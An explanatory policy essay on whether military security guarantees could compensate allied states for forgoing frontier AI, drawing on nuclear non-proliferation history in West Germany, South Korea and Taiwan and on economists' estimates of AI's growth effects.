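# Can military security guarantees replace the economic gains of frontier AI?

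## What a security guarantee offers and what giving up frontier AI would cost

A security guarantee is a promise by a stronger state, the protector, to defend another state, the ally, if a third one attacks it. During the Cold War, the United States made such promises partly to keep friendly countries from building nuclear weapons. An ally that trusted the American arsenal to protect it had less need for its own, which is why ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes?* ranks this protection as the best non-proliferation tool the United States had. Some people who want to limit the spread of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have a similar trade in mind, in which the ally would agree not to build such models and the protector would defend it.

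The objection is that nuclear weapons give a state little besides security, while frontier AI also promises growth, scientific discovery and industrial profit. Comparing AI with earlier targets of arms control, Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that nuclear weapons have purely military value, whereas AI is valuable to both armies and economies and has no substitute in either. If that is right, a promise of defence makes up for most of what an ally lost by forgoing nuclear weapons, but only part of what it would lose by forgoing frontier AI. Whether the bargain would still be worthwhile depends on what exactly the ally stops doing and how badly it needs defending.

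### Who would ask, and why

The published proposals differ widely in what they ask. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research everywhere, while people keep using existing safe AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes denying advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory regime, and suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier AI together in one large project.

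Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most explicit list of terms. The research group sketches a joint project by democracies to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. A country outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, some equity, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

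A commitment to respect a country's sovereignty is a promise not to attack it, which is much weaker than a promise to defend it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines pledges of this weaker kind, such as a leading state's pledge not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. But such a pledge covers only the weapons people can foresee. By the time unforeseen ones arrive, the lagging state may be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage.

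According to Forethought, a protector would care whether its friends build frontier AI mainly because a monopoly would give it time. A developer with even a short monopoly can slow down for a few months at a dangerous moment, ban some uses, and more easily guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. A state that slows down also does not want a less careful one to overtake it. MIRI addresses this worry and argues that control of chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold outsiders back.

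The leading AI country also has self-interested reasons to limit frontier AI elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that Washington would dislike a freely available model a few months behind the American ones, because it would reach terrorists and hostile states and would undercut companies whose revenue depends on selling exclusive models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that espionage and chip smuggling give a leading country preparing for war a reason to keep its best systems away from third countries. It also describes a rival view of AI as an economic resource like oil. A leading country with this view should object to rival producers but welcome foreign customers.

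### What the guarantee contains

A security guarantee is formally a treaty clause, and its wording affects what an ally must do. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment, defines a defence alliance as a formal agreement to assist an ally militarily when someone attacks its sovereignty or territory. The United States limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so when India fought Pakistan, a member, in 1971, that treaty gave Pakistan no claim to American help, although a separate 1959 agreement did. NATO's Article 5 is much broader and treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member still decides what action it deems necessary.

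A defence clause does little to deter an enemy who doesn't believe it. Extended deterrence means trying to discourage an attack on an ally by threatening to retaliate, often with nuclear weapons. According to the historian Dorondo (2019), it also involves conventional forces, missile defence, surveillance, and bases on the ally's soil, which save time because the troops are already there. Protectors usually sell or give the ally arms as well. These arrangements also place burdens on the ally. Bases cause political trouble at home and can become targets, and some allies provide the aircraft and storage for American nuclear weapons.

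The weak point of a security guarantee is its credibility. The old question about NATO was whether an American president would sacrifice Chicago to defend Hamburg. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured. An ally is therefore much harder to convince than an enemy, and this bargain requires the ally's agreement.

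Estimates of how reliably states honour their alliances vary widely. Storm reports that states honoured 74.5% of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1945. From 1816 to 2003 the figure is 50%, and about 41% for defence pacts alone. These numbers probably make alliances look worse than they are. Researchers count only the alliances that faced a war, so they miss pacts that deterred every attacker. They also count a promise as kept only if the ally joined the fighting, which leaves out arms, money and shows of force.

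### Forgoing development and forgoing access

An ally could agree not to develop frontier AI but still use models built abroad, or it could give up access to frontier AI altogether. People often confuse the two, though their costs differ greatly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls the first condition "dependency" and the second "weakness", and argues that states unable to build their own frontier AI will have to choose between them, with or without a security bargain. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

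A country without frontier AI loses the productivity its firms and offices would have gained, and the drugs, materials and designs its laboratories would have found sooner. It also loses some security. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a security deficit, since better models help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. If so, part of any security guarantee would go toward offsetting a deficit that the agreement itself had created.

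A country with secure access to frontier AI keeps most of the gains in productivity and discovery. A second Forethought essay explains how an importing country might even do well. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and capture as small a share of the gains as sellers of general-purpose technologies often have, much of the surplus goes to users. The essay advises middle powers (sizeable economies without a frontier developer) against building their own frontier AI.

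The remaining losses are harder to estimate, starting with rents, the profits above the normal return that a firm earns because few others can supply the same thing. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect rents to be thin at the companies that make models, because customers can switch supplier by changing a setting. In May 2026 they compared a popular Chinese model at $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text) with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Anthropic was then forecasting quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million, a margin near 5%. They argue that the large profits are in chips and memory, industries that an agreement not to train frontier models would not restrict. Their argument depends on the model market staying competitive, so as insurance they want middle powers to fund a shared open model one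 or two steps behind the frontier. An agreement that set its limit too low would forbid that model.

Giving up frontier AI would also cost an ally tax revenue. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) predicts that AI will move revenue from wages to capital, and from the countries that use AI to the countries that build it. Skilled people also tend to move to the countries that build it. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), a plan for an allied frontier laboratory, lists taxable salaries and a livelier local technology industry among the benefits of hosting one. An ally that forgoes development gives up those benefits.

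Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) identifies lost bargaining power as the greatest concern. A country that runs its hospitals, factories and armed forces on foreign models may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control, because the supplier's government can restrict access, as Washington briefly did in June 2026. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees merit in seeking protection through alignment with one superpower but warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the most advanced models. An ally that agreed only to forgo development can therefore end up without access as well.

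An ally should weigh these losses against the money it would save. Leicht roughly guesses that a competitive allied project would cost $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for some three million chips and the data centres to hold them. The yearly spending would be about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht thinks likeliest to join. The project might still fail, since well-funded American companies have also failed to keep up. Dasdan puts the cost of frontier development at only hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates differ largely because they count different things. Leicht's includes the experiments and internal use of models that lead up to a final training run, so it is the better guide to what staying at the frontier takes. If that is right, many allies had little chance of competing at the frontier anyway, and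 it should take little to compensate them for giving it up.

### When an ally should accept

The condition for a deal is simple to state. The value of the protection plus any side payments (money, technology or trade advantages that sweeten the agreement) must at least equal the gains the ally forgoes, after the ally marks down each promise by the chance that the other side will keep it. In symbols:

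p × V + q × S ≥ G

V is what the protection is worth in a year if the protector honours it, and p is the ally's estimate of the chance that it will. S is the yearly side payment and q the chance that it keeps coming, which may fall once the ally has nothing left to trade. G is the yearly gain forgone, net of the money saved by not building. For an ally that keeps the use of foreign models, G splits in two:

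G = D + (1 − a) × U

Here D is the net loss from not building (rents, taxes, people, bargaining power), U is the loss from having no frontier AI to use, and a is the chance that access lasts. The second term falls to zero if the supplier is reliable, but an unreliable supplier brings back the full loss from having no access, however generous the treaty seemed when it was signed.

V, the yearly value of a guarantee, is the fall in the yearly chance of war multiplied by what a war would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a war would cost a country five years' income and that a guarantee cuts the yearly chance of war from 1% to 0.2%. The guarantee is then worth 0.8% of five years' income, or 4% of a year's income, every year. Suppose also that the country's income grows at 2% a year under the agreement and would have grown at 3% without it. The shortfall is about 1% of its income after one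 year, 4% after four years and 10% after ten. After year 4, the country loses more each year than the guarantee is worth.

If the same country has a dangerous neighbour, and the guarantee cuts its yearly chance of war by five percentage points, protection is worth 25% of income a year. The income lost to slower growth takes about 23 years to match that. The table applies Storm's two fulfilment rates to both cases.

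| Cut in yearly chance of war | Chance the promise is kept | Protection, share of income | Lost growth overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 100% | 4% | about year 4 |
| 0.8 points | 74.5% | 3% | about year 3 |
| 0.8 points | 41% | 1.6% | year 2 |
| 5 points | 100% | 25% | about year 23 |
| 5 points | 74.5% | 19% | about year 18 |
| 5 points | 41% | 10% | about year 10 |

When the annual loss first exceeds the annual value of protection, the ally is still ahead overall, because protection was worth more than the losses in earlier years. If each year's share of income is weighted equally, total losses match the total value of protection after about 7 years for the safe country and about 43 for the threatened one. A government that cares mainly about the next decade would therefore sign if its country were threatened but hesitate if it were safe.

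Protection is worth a roughly constant share of income, while lost growth compounds, so a bare guarantee that looks fair at signing becomes a worse deal for the ally over time. This assumes that the growth rates differ permanently. The one-point gap is a placeholder, and estimates of AI's effect on growth run well below and well above it. Whether the loss grows over time matters as much as its size. A country that gets every model a year late but otherwise follows the same 3% growth path is about 3% poorer than it would have been, both this year and in thirty years, and a guarantee worth 4% of income covers that loss indefinitely. Much of the disagreement about the bargain is over whether an ally that keeps access would stay a fixed distance behind or fall further behind.

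The answer also depends on how threatened the ally is, but danger strengthens the protector's offer somewhat less than the lower half of the table implies. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler find that allies are more likely to break their commitments in riskier surroundings, so p tends to fall where V is highest. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California institute IGCC, notes that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are also the most sceptical that the alliance would defend them. On the other hand, five years' income is a low estimate of the loss from a war that might end a state's existence, and few governments would weigh that risk only by its average loss.

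An ally might also accept slower growth because it fears frontier AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed halt to a wartime alliance and concedes that states may give up real growth for a while. The reduced danger from AI belongs on the left side of the inequality, but only for governments that share this fear, and it comes from everyone stopping, including the protector.

V measures what the ally gains by signing compared with refusing, so an existing guarantee counts toward V only if refusing would put it at risk. If a protector would defend Japan either way, it has nothing new to offer. Brookings expects that Washington might use security relationships to discourage an independent middle-power effort. Leicht thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain are unlikely to join the $500 billion project, partly because they need security guarantees.

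## Allies that gave up nuclear weapons under American protection

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards nuclear weapons despite having American protection. None of them finished a bomb, and all three gave up the option of building one, which makes them the closest precedents for an ally that would forgo frontier AI in exchange for defence. In each case the United States had to add threats, and sometimes favours, to its existing promise of protection.

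### West Germany

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, calls the American commitment to West Germany perhaps the strongest in American history. It included a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops, and nuclear weapons on West German soil that German soldiers could physically access under a NATO plan. West Germany still wanted its own nuclear weapons. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy explains that an ally in a dangerous place wants both the guarantee and the bomb because it can never be sure what its protector will do in future. Gerzhoy traces German policy from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that West Germany backed down because the United States threatened to abandon it militarily and promised to stay if it complied.

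For a time the United States also offered West Germany a share in the weapons themselves through the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. When the Johnson administration dropped the plan, the West German government again showed some interest in building its own bomb. Miller infers that the prospect of shared control was crucial to the reassurance, and points out that Gerzhoy's theory leaves unclear how much reassurance an ally needs.

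Domestic politics, as well as American threats, affected when West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, opposed the treaty because he feared it would leave Germany "boxed in". The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, supported it, and West Germany signed only after the election of September 1969 made Brandt chancellor.

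West Germany gave up little besides the weapons themselves. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) notes that it has the means to enrich uranium, which concentrates the form that fissions easily, and to reprocess used reactor fuel, which extracts the plutonium. Either process can produce material for a power station or a bomb. The renunciation also became a diplomatic asset when Bonn repeated it in the 1990 treaty on German unity. A volume from the German Historical Institute describes this as probably the most important precondition for international recognition of unification.

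### South Korea and the French reprocessing plant

South Korea had to give up some nuclear technology as well as the weapon. Under a 1956 agreement, it already needed American consent to enrich or reprocess anything the United States had supplied. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites research in which Se Young Jang identifies this decision as a major catalyst for Project 890, the secret weapons programme that President Park Chung-hee then launched.

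The programme needed plutonium from a source that Washington did not control. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes South Korea's search for suppliers. In January 1972 South Korea approached American and Japanese firms for reprocessing technology, but American opposition ended that effort, and in May it turned to France. It also opened talks with Canada about heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and don't need enriched fuel from the United States. In October 1974 the French atomic energy commission signed a memorandum on reprocessing with Seoul, and on 12 April 1975 a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, signed the contract for a reprocessing plant.

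By then India had tested a nuclear device, in May 1974, with the help of a reactor from Canada. The embarrassed Canadians broke off talks on selling South Korea a research reactor and said they would sell it a power reactor only if it ratified the NPT. South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975. That June, Park told the *Washington Post* that if the Americans removed their nuclear umbrella, South Korea would have to develop its own capability.

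In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, the two White House aides told Henry Kissinger that South Korea could probably be persuaded to put off reprocessing to protect its supply of reactors, but would still have its basic reasons for wanting a bomb. They criticised a State Department proposal for ignoring Seoul's need for long-term nuclear guarantees and, in a phrase Burr quotes, "our inability to provide them". France would accept cancellation if somebody reimbursed the company's $4 million of expenses, but Lodal and Elliott could find no reasonable way for the United States to pay, since Congress would see a direct payment as buying the French off.

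In late summer 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the plant, on the terms Lodal and Elliott had described. If South Korea went ahead, it would jeopardise American nuclear assistance, in particular a pending loan for Kori II, its second American-built power reactor, from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender. If it cancelled, Washington would support a reprocessing plant for the whole region. Washington had used the bank's loans as leverage over South Korea before, in a purely commercial dispute. Multinational Monitor (1982) reports that in 1969 the Secretary of State had the embassy warn Seoul that the bank would not lend equivalent sums for other projects if a non-American company won the country's nuclear power contract.

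South Korea refused to cancel the plant. Its acting foreign minister told Sneider in September that the plant was for study, that Japan was doing the same thing, and that cancellation would cost South Korea its credibility with France. In October an American official answered the claim that the plant was too small to matter by saying that a year of uninterrupted running could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. South Korea's ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating", but his government refused again. In a November memo published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials warned that Congress would probably not approve the reactor credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Some of Kissinger's advisers detected "an element of bluff" in the Korean position, and on 2 December Kissinger decided to apply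 more pressure.

French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted a powerful American computer and American help with ballistic missiles, and he was holding back approval of the Korean project, although the atomic energy commission still wanted to sell. In mid-December the French company told a South Korean official that the president doubted Seoul's peaceful intentions, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled the project. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Seoul assured Canada in writing that it was not pursuing the plant, and the sale of the Canadian reactor went ahead the next day. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow".

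Choi and Lee believe that Park's government had for some time been willing to stop and was holding out for better terms. President Ford did assure Seoul that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay, and the two countries discussed further nuclear assistance in February and June 1976, though they never reopened their nuclear agreement. It is hard to say how much each inducement contributed. But Seoul had resisted for months while it had the alliance and knew its loan was in danger, and it gave way within weeks of learning that France would not deliver. The loss of the French supply was probably decisive, and the United States brought it about partly by offering France technology.

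Ford's assurance didn't last long. Park suspended the weapons programme in December 1976, according to a CIA chronology discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. By then Jimmy Carter had won the presidency after campaigning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but Lanoszka reports that South Korea continued to breach nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

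### Taiwan

Taiwan also hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) groups it with Japan and South Korea among the protected states that made some progress towards a bomb. The United States suppressed the Taiwanese programme in the 1970s, and did so quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. The activity later resumed, as it did in South Korea.

Taiwan is an unusual case because its formal guarantee ended before it gave up its remaining nuclear weapons work. The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later. Taiwan gave up the work in 1988, when the United States made it shut down a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist had defected. A treaty promise can't have restrained Taiwan by then, but Taiwan still depended on American arms, nuclear fuel and customers.

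### Did the guarantees cause the restraint?

Many states aligned with the United States considered nuclear weapons, but this does not show that American guarantees were ineffective. Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American clients that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka finds that about thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States, while only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. But the United States tended to protect countries with dangerous enemies, and several of these countries also had advanced industries. Such countries would have been tempted by the bomb with or without a guarantee, so the useful comparison is with similar countries that nobody protected.

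Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) comes closer to that comparison. It combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and finds that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. This is compatible with what happened in Bonn, Seoul and Taipei, because the odds of a weapons programme can remain high even after a guarantee lowers them. Some of the correlation may also come from states showing restraint in order to obtain a guarantee. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear security in philanthropy, describes these arrangements as transactional in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, because a state had to forgo nuclear ambitions to get protection.

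Lanoszka argues that because treaty wording is often vague, allies judge a security guarantee by the conventional troops behind it, even more than by the tactical nuclear weapons on their soil. On this account, large unilateral troop withdrawals revive an ally's interest in nuclear weapons. South Korea fits this well, since Park's nuclear programme followed the 1970 troop cut and the second scare followed Carter's withdrawal plan.

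Gerzhoy and Lanoszka disagree about what a protector can do once an ally has started a nuclear weapons programme. Gerzhoy argues that the protector can threaten to withdraw protection while promising to maintain it if the ally complies, and that the threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces. Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment drives an ally towards the bomb, threatening abandonment should make matters worse. He argues that a protector does better to threaten the ally's access to money and technology. The American cables to Seoul mostly support Lanoszka. In them, officials repeatedly warned about the Kori loan and future nuclear cooperation, although by November 1975 they were also linking the reprocessing plant to the state of the whole relationship.

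Miller argues instead that the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Deterred states never face sanctions, so a count of sanctions misses these successes. Miller dates the threat's credibility to the 1970s, when the United States suppressed the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Lanoszka doubts that other governments could have drawn a lesson from pressure that Washington applied in secret. However, the press learned of the dispute over the French plant in 1975, and Japanese diplomats came to the State Department for a briefing.

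The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose argument Choi and Lee summarise, puts less weight on the guarantee than on trade. She thinks that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons because their economies relied on a world market led by the United States. They could have lost access to that market by breaking American non-proliferation rules, and in her view the security a bomb offered was not worth that loss. North Korea, which traded little, had less to lose. Her argument is weaker at explaining why states sought nuclear weapons in the first place, since South Korea and Taiwan were already exporting heavily when they began.

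Solingen's argument may matter more than the others for a bargain over AI. It implies that allies had an economic reason to give up nuclear weapons, as their protector wanted, because doing so helped them grow. Frontier AI is different because an ally that wants to grow has a reason to build it, or at least to use it. A protector could again give allies an economic reason for restraint by making trade conditional on it, as Forethought's proposed terms would, but it would then be relying on access to its market as well as military protection.

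### What an ally lost by forgoing the bomb

Dasdan's claim that nuclear weapons have purely military value is nearly true for these allies. A weapons programme took money from other uses. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if a bomb required it. France, which built one, sought American technology partly to reduce its nuclear development costs. In the inequality, the forgone gain G was small for an ally without a bomb, and may have been negative after subtracting the savings.

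Prestige is the main exception. According to the Nautilus Institute's account, Park wanted nuclear weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. The cables also show how much South Koreans resented Washington for accepting reprocessing in Japan while forbidding it in South Korea. Sneider reported that the difference "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". A security guarantee does not address this kind of grievance, though equal treatment might. A protector that let some allies train frontier models and refused others could expect the same complaint.

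There were also some modest industrial benefits. The French atomic energy commission used exports to pay for further nuclear development. South Korean scientists regarded reprocessing as a legitimate part of the nuclear business and as a way to make their fuel go further when enriched uranium from the United States was hard to get. But France's representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". Lodal and Elliott judged that South Korea's power stations would not need reprocessing for several years, and perhaps not for the foreseeable future.

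The allies kept the valuable part of nuclear technology, which was electricity. Park's government was investing large sums in heavy industry, and Nautilus Institute's *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8* (2012) shows that it was still borrowing from the Export-Import Bank in 1979 to build more reactors for its growing economy. Article IV of the NPT protects this kind of use by affirming every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the treaty also calls for technical cooperation among members. The idea went back to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under that programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in return for assurances that nobody would use it for weapons.

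This exchange worked because physics provides a fairly clear boundary between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains that the United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to make bomb material. The treaty is less strict. As Robichaud points out, a member may enrich and reprocess under inspection and come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking it. South Korea's ratification therefore did not satisfy Washington, which also insisted on stopping the plant. It held South Korea to a stricter limit than the treaty set, and a stricter one than it applied to West Germany or Japan.

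### Can frontier AI be divided in the same way?

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI has no equivalent of the boundary between civil and military nuclear programmes. The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison, and a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. An ally therefore can't give up the dangerous capabilities and keep the rest.

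Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons to drop the nuclear comparison. The first is that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the most important use of nuclear technology. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its uses will probably be commercial. Dasdan's objection is based on the same point.

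They also argue that no one can withhold AI as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. The non-proliferation system is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition. One Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, and one American company dominates their design. But smugglers have taken chips to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Trained models are software, so anyone who has a copy can make more.

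An agreement with a willing ally does not require cutting off supplies as completely as a blockade of an enemy does. The protector needs the ally to keep its word, and it can see a large data centre in a friendly country. But it would still have to worry about other suppliers, as Washington did with France in 1975. If another country offered chips or a strong open model, the ally could accept, or use the offer to demand more in return for restraint. Washington could bargain with a French president who wanted missile technology, but it would have no similar way to bargain with a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

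Horowitz and Kahn's last reason is that AI becomes more useful by degrees as it improves, unless some future breakthrough gives its owner a lasting lead. With nuclear weapons, what matters is whether a state has one, because even a single old-fashioned bomb transforms its position. AI's gradual gains make an agreement harder to write, because no natural threshold separates permitted models from forbidden ones, and any limit on computing power will need frequent revision. They are mostly good news for the ally, which can use a model nine-tenths as good as the best and keep much of the benefit.

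Those who find the nuclear comparison useful concede much of this. Robichaud agrees that the comparison can break down quickly and that experts have not settled which AI activities are unsafe. The Asterisk essay makes the narrower claim that powerful technologies don't always spread. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The early NPT was weak, "a white picket fence", but governments strengthened the non-proliferation system after shocks such as the Indian test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Computing power could be the AI equivalent of bomb fuel, since the clusters that train large models are expensive and visible. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* notes that some current proposals explicitly borrow Eisenhower's framework.

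The history shows that governments can turn down a weapon they could acquire. It is weaker evidence that they would turn down a source of income, since by Robichaud's account most states decided against nuclear weapons after weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. He accepts that blocking all further AI development would be undesirable.

Fuel supply is the part of the nuclear bargain that transfers best to AI. A country that runs reactors on imported fuel and doesn't enrich uranium resembles an ally that uses foreign models and doesn't train its own. Such countries get nearly all the economic value of nuclear power and leave enrichment, the sensitive step, to others. The comparison is weaker when a supplier stops delivering. A light-water reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, which gives its owner time to find another source, but a company that hosts a model abroad can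 cut off an ally's access almost at once.

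## How much growth is at stake, and how a growth gap becomes a military gap

An ally without AI would lose whatever AI adds to growth, and economists' estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than ten. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) collects estimates, mostly for the United States, that range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Productivity here means the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For comparison, electricity may have added about 0.9 points a year in Europe once firms had widely adopted it, and computers and the internet about 0.5 points in the United States.

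### Counting tasks

The cautious estimates come from multiplying the share of work that AI will change by the saving on that work. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, explains how two versions of this calculation reach very different answers. The economist Daron Acemoglu counts tasks that account for 20% of American wages as exposed to AI and assumes that automating 23% of those will be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. He puts the saving in labour costs on them at 27%. Since wages are only part of costs, his estimate of the productivity gain is about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume that 60% of tasks are exposed, that half of those are worth automating and that the saving is 40%. Their middle estimate is 6.8%.

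The low figure depends on outdated inputs. Acemoglu's 20% draws on ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of machine vision. Newer models can do far more. Slow adoption is a better reason for caution. Fewer than one in five American firms use AI, according to the World Bank, and electricity took decades to raise productivity because factories had to change their layout to benefit from it.

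The World Bank also estimates what larger effects would mean for the world. It expects productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year without AI. Its three scenarios add 0.6, 1 and about 1.9 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2039. The third assumes that the whole world repeats the best decade any economy has had. Compounded, these gains would leave the world about 9%, 15% and 30% richer in 2039 than it would be without AI.

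### The gap between countries

Those scenarios give every country the same gain. Cerutti and colleagues instead start with a benchmark gain in productivity and scale it for each region:

regional gain = benchmark × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI can affect. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 for a region that can get all the AI technology it wants. The results then go into a model of the world economy in which firms invest and regions trade. The table shows the rise in output after ten years, assuming every region has full access.

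| Region | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other emerging economies | 3.0–3.2% | 1.0–1.1% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

With equal access, America's rich allies end the decade only about 1% behind it, although American companies make most of the leading models. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues studied 56 economies and 16 industries for the Bank for International Settlements, and they also expect advanced economies to gain more than emerging ones in the near term. The countries most likely to be offered protection in return for restraint are therefore among those with the most to gain from using AI.

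The IMF economists also modeled restricted access by halving the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. This lowered those countries' output after ten years by about 1%, roughly a third of what they would have gained. The economists did not model restricted access for an advanced economy. If a rich ally lost the same proportion of its gain, the same restriction would lower its output by about 1.5%, and losing AI altogether might lower it by nearly 5%. The larger loss is slightly more than protection was worth each year to the safe country in the first section's example.

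### If AI also does the research

All these figures treat AI as a one-off improvement that spreads over a decade or so. Much larger ones come from models in which AI also helps to produce new ideas, which then make further automation possible. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of this kind and find that growth speeds up, but slowly, because production depends on "weak links". Their formula for total output Y is

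Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, this becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. If a machine then performs the first task without limit, total output rises only to 2. Workers whom the machine replaces can move to the second task and raise output again, but the slower task always sets the ceiling.

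Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American history and calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (They identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic".) If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage.

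Others expect weak links to stop limiting growth sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor responding to a talk by Jones, gives the growth rate in his fastest scenario as 13% by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that reinforce each other. Discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, this happens within six years.

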